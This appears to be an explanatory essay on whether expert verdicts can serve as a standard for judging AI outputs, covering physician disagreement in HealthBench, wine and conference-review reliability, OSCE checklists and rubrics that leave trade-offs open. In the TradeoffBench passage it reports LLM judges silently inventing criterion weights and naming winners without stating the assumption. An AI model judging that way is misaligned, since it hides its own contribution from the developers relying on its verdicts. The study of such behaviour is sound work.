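Researchers use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and good experiments, and few can say what theirs consists of. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores part of this ability without a rubric or an expert's verdict. It sets eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model, and measures the quality of the final result.

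The model under test only designs experiments and interprets their results. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions. The best human attempt at each problem is the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model has a multiplier of 2.

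Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by the model cost about $280 on average, and one by an expert about $9,100. The experts were still better at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

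Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted. None contained a component new to the literature, but none of the experts' solutions did either. This may be because 40 hours on one processor is not enough time to invent one, or because these problems don't require a new one.

The problems came with a fast and accurate score, which working researchers seldom have. For four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if the models' success depends partly on having results to guide them.

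TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, because every participant was given one. When *rTaste* (2026) had models propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper, most proposals were sound but few opened a new direction. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and scored their answers against those of experienced researchers, who had discussed their disagreements before settling on a final view. Humans matched the researchers' preference an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to better research, so the model's lower figure could reflect worse judgement or just different judgement.

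### What learning from examples requires

A standard can be learned from verdicts only if the verdicts are consistent enough. Individual experts need not be very consistent, because random variation tends to cancel out over many examples. Gong and colleagues' models learned from journals even though editors hardly agree. But lasting disagreement does not cancel out. If half of all dietitians would score a reply that mentions fasting at 2 out of 10 and the other half at 8, a model fitted to their average will score it at 5, which none of them would accept.

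The examples must also cover the cases the system will meet. Gong and colleagues tested their management models on the other seven fields, and average accuracy fell to between 32% and 38%. Shortening the pitches had little effect on their largest model, but a smaller one's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that it had learned features of the longer text and not much about the ideas. Rare faults are even harder to cover. If one dietary reply in 500 contains a dangerous sentence, a training set as large as the one Page used in 1995 would include about two such replies.

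Finally, learning a standard from examples requires the standard to stay the same. Gong and colleagues trained one model on management articles from 2015 to 2020, and it was right about new articles 46.7% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent articles. The model trained on older articles predicted the top tier about 50% too often, apparently because journals had become harder to get into. Someone who keeps a rubric can update it the day dietary guidelines change, but a model trained on old verdicts will keep applying the old guidelines until experts have scored enough new replies to retrain it.

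## Do experts agree enough to serve as the standard?

Developers who train or test an automated judge on experts' verdicts assume that the experts share a standard. If two dietitians often disagree about the same reply, as the noise account predicts, a judge that matches one will often disagree with the other. Its low agreement may then reflect the dietitians' differences more than its own errors.

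### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench includes physicians' rubrics and their verdicts on models' responses. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. Each verdict records whether one response to one conversation meets one criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 combinations of conversation, response and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of them.

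Agreement on more than three quarters of cases sounds high, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77.0% of the time. Two physicians who gave verdicts at random with that pass rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4%, of cases. Kappa compares the two rates of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{0.225}{0.354} \approx 0.36$$

This is an approximation because it assumes that exactly two physicians judged each case (94.1% of cases had two) and that all physicians pass the same share of cases.

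Differences in severity between physicians explain almost none of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts was due to which physician was judging. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are harder to meet than others, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing the verdicts of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of splits by 0.06 percentage points. A developer could therefore gain very little by correcting for strict and lenient physicians. Physicians also split about as often within their own specialty as outside it, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person had judged.

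### What the unexplained variance contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% of the variance as noise, from physicians' lasting reactions to particular kinds of case and their momentary variation. This overstates the noise, because their model has a term for the physician and one for the criterion but none for the case. Suppose four physicians check two replies against a criterion that requires advice to call an ambulance, and all four pass one reply and fail the other. Although they agree perfectly, the model would assign all of the variance to the remainder, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains why only one reply passed.

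Kappa offers a rough correction. Two physicians judging the same case have the criterion and the response in common, and kappa is approximately the share of variance that comes from what they have in common. If that share is 36% and the criterion accounts for 16%, then about 20% comes from differences between responses that both physicians recognise:

| Source of variance in the verdicts | Approximate share |
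|---|---|
| Physician's overall severity | 2% |
| Criterion | 16% |
| Differences between responses that physicians agree on | 20% |
| Disagreement over particular cases | 62% |

About a quarter of what Borgohain and Mariathas call noise is agreement about quality. The remainder is still the largest part of the total. Borgohain and Mariathas cannot tell how much of the remainder is lasting opinion and how much is momentary, because no physician judged the same case twice.

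They also tried to predict which cases would split the physicians. A model using features such as the length of the criterion did only slightly better than chance, and one using a numerical representation of the whole text did no better. They conclude that about 97% of the variance in disagreement is unexplained. But whether two physicians disagree on a case is partly luck, so even someone who knew that the chance was 22.5% could not say whether they would. A factor can therefore make disagreement much more likely and still explain little of the variance.

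### Missing information

Missing information had the clearest effect on whether judges disagreed. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Judges split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that medicine has no settled answer. When the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, they split on 28.0% of cases, so the odds of a split more than doubled.

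Missing information explains only 3.4% of the variance in splitting, but its practical effect is larger than that suggests. If conversations with missing information had led to splits no more often than the others, there would have been about 30% fewer splits across these 8,526 cases.

Suppose a user asks whether daily ibuprofen is safe but doesn't give an age or mention any illness. One physician pictures a healthy adult, another an older patient with weak kidneys. They may apply the same standard and still reach opposite verdicts on a reassuring reply. Physicians may agree more easily on replies to a medical question that is unsettled, because they all expect a good reply to admit that it is.

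Borgohain and Mariathas did not hold the criterion constant in this comparison, so some of the difference may arise because the criteria for conversations with missing information were harder to apply. Physicians still disagreed on about one case in eight when no information was missing.

### Agreement in other panels

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to the Japanese health system. For each conversation, two physicians who had not worked on the adaptation judged whether a model's response met the criteria. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, slightly less often than the HealthBench physicians. But their kappa was higher, at 0.51, apparently because passes and failures were about equally common.

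The same physicians also reviewed the wording and content of the criteria. Their 93.7% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from the 955 of 1,020 criteria that both approved. At least one physician objected to each of the other 65, and the figures imply that they gave the same verdict on only about one of those.

Disagreement is just as common outside medicine. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of its submissions to two committees that did not know about each other. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Random decisions with the same acceptance rate would have differed on 35.1%.

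| Who judged what | Observed agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians on health responses (Borgohain and Mariathas) | 77.5% | 65% | 0.36 |
| Physicians on health responses in Japan (Hisada and colleagues) | 75.6% | 50% | 0.51 |
| Committees on research papers (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | 77.0% | 65% | 0.34 |

The NeurIPS figure is the more striking because each verdict came from a committee. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers, who discussed it before an area chair made a recommendation, so individual reviewers probably agree even less. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about the best papers. One committee chose 29 to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three were on both lists. An experiment with about 170 papers at the 2014 conference, which Cortes and Lawrence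 (2021) revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, had found similar disagreement.

Experts agree more when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians used reference answers to mark short answers to examination-style questions. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61. They agreed far less when they rated the difficulty of the questions without a reference, scoring 0.21 on a comparable measure.

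### When a model agrees with experts better than they agree with each other

In a study by Hisada and colleagues, two reviewers gave verdicts, and a group including physicians settled their disagreements to produce a final set. The study compared nine configurations of model judges with this final set. All nine agreed with it more closely than the two reviewers had agreed with each other, and the best had a kappa of 0.70.

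This does not make the models better judges than the physicians, because a settled verdict is easier to match than another individual's opinion. When two physicians disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, the final verdict must match one of theirs. If the group kept the verdicts on which both physicians agreed, the average physician matched the final verdict on those 75.6% of items plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or about 88%. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.75, slightly above the best model's. The calculation favours the physicians because their verdicts helped to make the standard, so the best model may be about as good a judge as one physician.

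Philipp and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing each physician against the consensus of the others. The physicians had an average kappa of 0.709, and the best model had 0.694. So on questions with a reference answer, replacing one physician with that model would change the panel's level of agreement very little.

### Judging the same thing twice

Giving experts the same item again, as researchers did with the radiologists, can show how much of their disagreement comes from individual experts being inconsistent. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 wine judges a year for four years. Each panel tasted 30 wines, including three glasses from the same bottle. About a tenth of the judges kept all three within one medal category. Another tenth sometimes rated the same wine anywhere from bronze to gold. Judges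 were more consistent about wines they disliked.

In *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) compared the results the same wines received at different competitions. Of 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, and 84% of those winners received no award in at least one other competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another.

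Wine judges may be unusually inconsistent because they taste many wines in a row and seldom learn whether a score was right, but physicians can be inconsistent too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between harmless and cancerous tissue, they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. In another study Borgohain and Mariathas cite, agreement on such biopsies was 48%. If individual pathologists change their own diagnoses about half the time, their disagreement with colleagues is weak evidence that they hold different standards.

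### Undertrained, fallible or seeing different things

Medical educators have argued for decades about why examiners disagree over trainee doctors. Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the 'black box' differently*, divide the explanations into three:

- Assessors are undertrained. They don't know the criteria well enough or apply them wrongly. Many compare trainees with themselves, although their own clinical skills vary. The remedy is training.
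- Assessors are fallible. Memory and attention are limited, so stereotypes, time pressure and the quality of the previous candidate affect everyone's verdicts, including those of well-trained people. More detailed checklists could make this worse by giving assessors more to keep in mind.
- Assessors see different real aspects of the work. Each has learned from different patients and colleagues, and so notices different things in a complex performance. Their verdicts may conflict and still all be legitimate.

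If assessors disagree because they are undertrained or fallible, each performance has one correct score and disagreement is error. If they disagree because they notice different real aspects of the performance, there may be no single correct score. Gingerich and colleagues think all three explanations can be true at once, and that their importance depends on the task. They compare clinical tasks to football goals of different sizes, where a bigger goal means more acceptable ways to do the task. There are few acceptable ways to insert a tube into a major vein, so assessors should agree closely about how well a trainee has done it. There are many good ways to break bad news, though still plenty of bad ones, so assessors can reasonably differ.

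Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, note that high-stakes clinical examinations usually treat all disagreement between examiners as error. This suits examinations meant to compare candidates under equal conditions. A candidate who fails because of an examiner's particular interests has a fair complaint, even if the examiner was insightful.

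### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Lack of training seems to explain some of the disagreement between examiners, mostly near the pass mark. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* (Thampy, Callanan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies. Some reported modest gains in accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or found that examiners had simply become stricter. In a trial at 12 medical schools with 171 assessors, one group watched and discussed two sample performances with agreed scores before marking two more. The training did not improve accuracy overall, but it improved the scoring of a borderline performance and brought outlying examiners closer to the rest.

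Even when training succeeds, examiners can learn to agree on a mistake, as the corn judges may have done. Edwards and colleagues interviewed examiners and found that some adjusted their standards to fit the agreed score, while others dismissed it, particularly when they found its justification unconvincing. An examiner who refuses to adjust may be stubborn or may have noticed something the panel missed.

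If experts are fallible, we should expect them to contradict themselves, as Hodgson and the studies of pathologists found. We should also expect irrelevant changes to affect their verdicts. An examination board could test this by having markers grade the same script, some after an excellent script and others after a poor one.

The idea that experts see different real aspects of a work needs stricter evidence. An expert should give the same verdict weeks later, point to the feature that led to it, and persuade colleagues that the feature matters, even if they would give it less weight. No study described here meets all three conditions. In the study by Govaerts and colleagues, supervisors commented on different aspects of the same consultation but did not judge it again weeks later.

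At NeurIPS, two committees reviewed some of the same papers. After the decisions, the organisers showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed. They received answers about 99 papers. In 48% of answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that reviewers may stand by a verdict because opinions are hard to change once formed. But a parallel survey found that co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better around a third of the time. Careless reading is unlikely to explain this, because co-authors know their own papers well.

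Some of the NeurIPS disagreements arose simply because only one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The two committees could hold exactly the same standard and still disagree, as physicians can when they picture different patients. Telling each committee what the other knew would resolve the disagreement.

### What averaging gains and loses

A common response to disagreement is to collect several verdicts and average them. If $r$ is the correlation between two experts, the average of $k$ experts will correlate with the average of another $k$ by

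$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If the correlation between individual physicians' verdicts ($r$) is 0.36, roughly the HealthBench figure, the average verdict of two physicians has a reliability of 0.53, rising to 0.74 with five and 0.85 with ten. Most HealthBench cases have only two physicians, so when they disagree, there is no majority to show which verdict is unusual.

The formula holds whether experts differ at random or have lasting differences of opinion, as long as each panel is a random sample of the profession. A repeatable average therefore doesn't prove that experts share a standard, and how useful the average is depends on why they disagree.

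Averaging experts' scores works best when their errors are momentary, because such errors tend to cancel out. According to a summary from UC Davis, a 15-year study found that combining the scores of three expert tasters made the results more consistent for red wines, though less clearly for whites. Averaging does not remove errors that all the experts share. For example, if every examiner marks a candidate more harshly for following a brilliant one, the average will also be too harsh.

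If experts are undertrained, a larger panel may only make their mistakes more consistent. Suppose dietary guidelines changed last year and six in ten dietitians have not read the new ones. A majority vote will usually favour the old advice, and more reliably as the panel grows. It would be better to let the dietitians discuss their reasons, as the group that settled the Japanese verdicts could, because one person who knows the new guidelines can correct the rest.

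Averaging experts' judgements loses the most when they notice different real aspects of the same case. A lone physician who notices a dangerous drug interaction will be outvoted by four who do not. The NeurIPS organisers avoided this by accepting any paper that either committee recommended, unless the other had found a fatal flaw, as happened with four papers. Gingerich and colleagues suggest that medical schools collect judgements until they stop adding new interpretations, and preserve any minority view that several assessors share.

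A developer could also stop assuming there is a single correct score. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* (2026), which compares a model's scores for medical students with their teachers' scores, treats one teacher's score as a single draw from the range that other teachers might have given. On this view, the model only needs to stay within the range of acceptable human variation. That is a reasonable target for a skill like breaking bad news, where good assessors differ. But if the teachers differ because they are careless, their range will be wide enough to include a careless model's scores, so somebody first has to decide which human scores are acceptable.

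## How much of an expert standard can be written down?

Medical schools have been turning expert standards into checklists since the 1970s, when they introduced the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move through a series of short stations, carrying out a task at each one, often with an actor playing the patient, while an examiner marks them. The examiner can use a checklist, giving marks for specific actions such as asking about allergies, or a global rating, which judges overall performance on one or a few broad scales. Researchers can compare both kinds of score for the same candidates to see what the checklist leaves out.

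### Checklists and global ratings

The best-known comparison is Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes apiece. The experienced doctors scored significantly higher than the other two groups on global ratings but significantly lower on checklists. If experience makes doctors better at interviewing, the checklists gave the best group the lowest scores.

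Examiners may have recognised an experienced colleague's manner and rated it generously. A study of surgeons is harder to explain that way. In 1996, Regehr and colleagues examined 53 trainee surgeons, with one to six years of training, at eight stations where they performed operations on models. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist for the operation and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

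Regehr and colleagues found that surgical trainees' checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in how long they had trained. Adding a global rating from the surgeon who filled in the checklist raised this to 71%, so the surgeon had noticed signs of skill that were not on the list. The results were very similar when the researchers predicted separate evaluations of how well the operations had turned out. Filling in the checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

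Global ratings were also more consistent from station to station, with a reliability of 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for checklists. That comparison slightly favours global ratings, because surgeons can use the same broad scales for every operation but need a different checklist for each.

*A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) explains why experience can lower a checklist score. Beginners collect a lot of information because they don't yet know which facts will matter. Experienced doctors skip the less relevant steps and concentrate on the central problem.

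Suppose a medical school tests candidates on a patient who complains of tiredness, using a checklist that gives a mark for each of ten questions. A student asks all ten and scores 10. An experienced doctor notices that the patient is pale, asks three questions about blood loss, orders a blood test and scores 3. A longer checklist would widen the gap. The school could excuse candidates from a question when something they have already noticed makes it unnecessary, but it would need to foresee everything they might notice.

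Candidates also adapt to how they expect examiners to score them. Mahmoud cites a study in which students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions and scored better on the checklist than on the global rating. Students who expected a global rating asked more open questions and scored better on that rating than on the checklist. A checklist that teachers wrote to describe good interviewing can therefore change how students interview.

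Three years later, the same team tried to find out what a better checklist should contain. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), they kept the same group sizes and interview format and classified every remark by type. Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the experienced doctors'. Only the pattern of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The team concluded that the marks of expertise were "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification".

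This is weaker support for tacit knowledge than it sounds. With 14 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Sorting remarks by type also ignores their content, so a question about blood loss counts the same as one about hobbies. Someone who knew the case could have written down why the question about blood loss was better.

### Later evidence in favour of checklists

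Checklists have since done better than these early studies suggested. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) cites a systematic review of 45 studies that used both checklists and global ratings to assess simulated clinical work. Reliability between examiners was about the same for checklists (0.81) and global ratings (0.78), and their scores correlated at 0.76. Global ratings were still more consistent from station to station (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists). The paper also cites a 2019 study in which checklists were as sensitive as rating scales to differences in expertise, though all the candidates were still in training.

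Mahmoud's own results point the same way. Examiners gave 71 final-year students both kinds of score, and the two correlated at 0.86. One examiner gave both scores at each station, so the first may have influenced the second. Final-year students are also unlikely to have learned which steps they can safely skip. A checklist may well describe what a competent beginner should do but become a worse guide as people gain experience, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus would expect of any set of rules.

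Checklists have changed too. Examiners at the medical school that Homer and colleagues studied used to tick off dozens of separate actions. A typical station now has 13 items, some of which, such as prescribing, combine several actions. The examiner grades these larger items as inadequate, adequate or excellent. Such a checklist works partly because it lets examiners judge holistically within each item.

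### Choosing the items and their weights

Experts also have to agree on what goes into a checklist. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* reports that doctors who write these checklists often disagree about which items to include and how much each should count. They disagree particularly often about physical examinations, where their opinions depend on their specialty and where they trained.

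Homer and colleagues measured how much the weights matter by rescoring a final-year examination with simpler ones. Only eight candidates (3%) got a different result. Five passed with the simpler weights but failed with the real ones, and three did the opposite. This fits Dawes's finding that weights make little difference to predictions overall. But if about a tenth of candidates were close to the pass mark, as Homer and colleagues assume, the choice of weights decided the result for nearly a third of that group.

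Even with carefully chosen weights, the total can differ from the overall judgement of the examiner who awarded the marks. Tavakol and Pinner (2018), in *Enhancing Objective Structured Clinical Examinations through visualisation of checklist scores*, describe a station where the examiner rated two students as failing overall, although their checklist marks were high enough to pass. At another, some students the examiner rated as good failed on the checklist. Tavakol and Pinner suspect the examiners are at fault and suggest retraining them, whereas Sadler would suspect the preset criteria.

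Some of these mismatches are easy to fix. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* warns that candidates can miss an essential step and still pass, but the school can make that step compulsory.

### Criteria that change during grading

People often discover what they want from a piece of work only when they see an example that lacks it. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They had built a tool that helps software developers write criteria for a language model's output and check whether automated graders agree with the developers' own verdicts. The nine developers who tried it needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria and reinterpret the ones they had. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

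A dietitian scoring replies might begin with the criterion that a reply should give an acceptable calorie deficit. The tenth reply gives one but also tells the client to weigh every meal. Thinking of clients with eating disorders, the dietitian adds a criterion against obsessive tracking, which nothing in the first nine replies would have prompted. If the dietitian had written the rubric without reading any replies, an automated judge applying it correctly would have passed the tenth.

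Drift shows that the first draft of a rubric is usually incomplete, not that the standard is impossible to write down. If the dietitian changes the criteria less often as more replies are graded, grading is a good way to uncover knowledge the dietitian hadn't put into words. If the changes never stop, or the dietitian later reverses them, the standard either depends on the particular replies or is partly noise. Regrading the early replies with the final criteria would help tell these possibilities apart. Shankar and colleagues suspected that some criteria depend on the outputs people see, in which case preparation alone could not produce a finished rubric.

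*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that tried to write criteria with experts. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks with three developers who were building a chatbot to advise university teachers. The developers first drafted criteria from online "best practice" guides, but found the results too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two teaching experts.

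The experts edited the draft criteria, then compared the chatbot's replies with the scores an LLM judge had given them. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the numerical scales and added context. They made no major changes to the structure, either then or after trying the chatbot themselves. The lack of major changes could mean that the draft was nearly right, but the workshops gave the experts little chance to find out. They couldn't see how an edit changed the judge's scores, though one of them asked to. Some also kept judging the chatbot when they were supposed to be judging the criteria.

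After the workshops, the developers had their own reasons for keeping or dropping a criterion. The technical lead said that if most scores on a criterion were perfect, it might not be important, and the team would try one that distinguished the two models. This is sensible for comparing two chatbots, but it could remove a criterion the experts regard as essential. Nearly every reply may respect a teacher's confidentiality, for example, and the criterion would matter only for the rare reply that did not.

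### Rubrics that leave the winner open

A rubric can list every relevant criterion and still not say what to do when they conflict. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a simple example. A visitor asks how to get to campus. Response A says to walk or take the bus, and adds that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Response B briefly recommends one way to travel. The rubric has four criteria, and it allows the two weightings below and any mixture of them:

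| Criterion | Response A | Response B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Total for A** | | | **0.70** | **0.30** |
| **Total for B** | | | **0.30** | **0.70** |

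Everyone could agree on all eight passes and failures and still disagree about which response is better. Pan and colleagues propose that a judge should name a winner only if that response wins under every weighting the rubric allows. Let $x_k$ be 1 if A does better on criterion $k$, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are level, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. A's lead is then

$$L(w) = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

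The rubric supports A if A's lead, $L(w)$, is above zero for every allowed set of weights, and B if the lead is always below zero. Here the lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither.

One sentence can supply the missing information. If $s$ is the combined weight of the first two criteria, the other two share $1 - s$, and A leads by $s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1$. A therefore wins whenever $s$ is more than one half. The rubric's writer could settle the matter by adding that variety and cost together count for more than brevity and decisiveness. That might be right for a first-time visitor but wrong for someone running late, so the writer may need a different sentence for each kind of reader.

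Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench to see how LLM judges handle such conflicts. It consists of pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as arithmetic and unit conversion, compared on five criteria. In the main experiment, the judges received a correct list of which answer was better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the answers. They were also given an explicit rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must say that the rubric does not determine a winner, and may not invent weights or count how many criteria each answer wins.

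Six models that anyone can download, answering without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled every pair without a conflict, but they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, depending on the model. Many of these choices changed when Pan and colleagues swapped the labels of the two answers. In the 577 cases where the model kept its choice, it always chose the answer that was better on more criteria. The models had in effect given every criterion equal weight, which the instructions forbade.

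Reasoning before answering almost eliminated this mistake in three models, which broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol also followed the rule when it had to read the answers itself, naming no winner in any of 400 presentations of a conflict (200 pairs, each in both orders).

Then Pan and colleagues removed the rule and left the trade-offs unspecified, as most rubrics do. GPT-6.1-sol now named a winner in 176 of the 400 presentations. In 119 of those 176 (29.8% of all presentations), it stated no assumption about which criteria mattered more. Developers who read such a verdict could not tell that the model had supplied part of the standard itself.

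Human experts presumably do the same, since a dietitian who prefers one of two replies seldom states any weights. But the dietitian's unstated priorities may come from years of practice, and a model's may not match them.

TradeoffBench was designed to contain many conflicts, so it does not show how often they arise in ordinary work. Pan and colleagues also analysed HUMAINE, a collection of people's judgements of chatbots on four criteria. In 78% of 30,425 comparisons, one chatbot was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so the weights could not have changed the result. In the rest, the chatbots tied on every criterion or the criteria conflicted. Requiring each weight to be between 20% and 40% settled another 2.5% of comparisons. These verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% where there was no conflict.

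### Agreeing on the criteria and disagreeing on the work

Even after the trade-offs are settled, people apply the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then say which is better overall. For 2,707 verdicts, Pan and colleagues predicted that the person would choose whichever response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

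Predictions based on the person's own scores on the three criteria were wrong 0.6% of the time, compared with 28.8% for predictions based on the average scores of the other three people. Using one other person's scores instead of the average gave a similar gap.

All four people had the same three criteria, and both predictions used the same rule for combining them. The people differed in whether they found a particular response more helpful or more truthful. This fits Kant's point that a rule cannot decide whether a particular case falls under it. The 0.6% may be too favourable, because people who had already formed an overall preference could have adjusted their separate scores to fit it.

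People who cannot say how they weight criteria may still reveal it through their choices. For each of 80 people in MultiPref, Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier comparisons in which the criteria conflicted and worked out which weightings fitted that person's verdicts. These weightings settled 110 later comparisons that the criteria alone had left open. The person had named a winner in 106 of these, and the inferred weights favoured the other response in 16 (15%). A few examples therefore recovered much of what people had not written down, as the learning account predicts. For two of the 80, no weighting fitted their choices. These two may have been inconsistent, or may have judged in a way that no weighted sum can express.

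### Two ways of grading professional work

Two recent tests of AI systems on professional work use expert judgement in very different ways. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI collected tasks from people in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals in the same occupation then saw the request and unlabelled pieces of work, some by a person and some by a model, and said which they preferred. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders had no rubric, and they often considered style, appearance and relevance as well as correctness.

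*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind test of 200 tasks that depend on reading drawings, charts, maps and scans. An expert wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 71 criteria. Each criterion states what to look for, such as the correct value and how far an answer may differ from it. In the agreement study, experts marked each criterion as met or not met.

| | GDPval | MKA |
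|---|---|---|
| What the experts judged | Which piece of work is better overall | Whether the work meets each criterion |
| Agreement between experts | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Agreement between experts and the automated grader | 65.7% | 96.2% |

The percentages are not quite comparable. GDPval lets graders call a tie, which counts as half agreement with a preference for either side. By that measure, two experts choosing at random would average at least 50% agreement, so the GDPval experts' 70.8% corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.42. Kappa between the MKA experts was 0.996. The tasks and the grader models also differed.

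Still, the experts in MKA agreed almost unanimously, far more than any of the panels of physicians and reviewers described earlier. This suggests that experts can remove almost all disagreement about a piece of work by writing down in enough detail what to check.

MKA's automated grader agreed with experts far more often than GDPval's did, but it did worse when compared with a second expert. In GDPval, the grader disagreed with an expert 34% of the time, only slightly more often than another expert would (29%). In MKA, the grader disagreed 3.8% of the time and another expert would have disagreed 0.2% of the time, so the grader was about 19 times as likely to disagree. An automated grader can look almost as good as an expert when experts are divided, and its mistakes are easier to see when the criteria leave little room for legitimate differences.

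### Did the expertise move into the rubric?

The experts who marked MKA's criteria were much closer to matching, the simplest of the GCSE examiners' strategies, than to judging. Most of the judgement had happened earlier, when an expert with at least five years' experience spent three to eight hours on each task, which included assembling the files, solving the problem and writing the rubric. Almost every criterion had a justification citing where the answer was in the files. The automated grader did not need the files because the rubric already contained the answers.

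For these tasks, experts wrote down much of what they knew, but each rubric set a standard for only one task. The rubric for a solar survey of Nottingham's council buildings is no help in judging a survey of another city, and somebody would have to spend several more hours writing a new one. Examination boards likewise have to produce a new mark scheme for every paper. Deciding what a good answer to a new problem should contain still depends on the people who write the rubrics.

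Disagreement between experts may also have moved from the marking to the choice of criteria. One expert wrote each MKA rubric and a second reviewed the task. Two experts working separately might have chosen different criteria or weights, as doctors do when they write OSCE checklists. The agreement study could not test this, because its three experts all marked against the same rubric. Their 99.8% agreement means that the criteria were clear, but it doesn't show that they were the right ones.

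The agreement study covered only 50 of the 200 tasks and only criteria weighted 3 to 5 on a five-point scale, about half of the total. Singh and colleagues removed redundant checks that strong pieces of work had passed, to balance passes and failures. They warn that the grader's 96.2% figure may not apply to minor formatting checks. Removing those passes could have lowered the figure, so the overall effect of the selection is unclear.

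Singh and colleagues compared the grader with experts on each criterion and on the resulting total scores. The totals correlated at 0.97, but both came from the same rubric. The researchers did not ask the experts for an overall verdict, so the study leaves open whether an expert would prefer a report that scores 75% to one that scores 65%.

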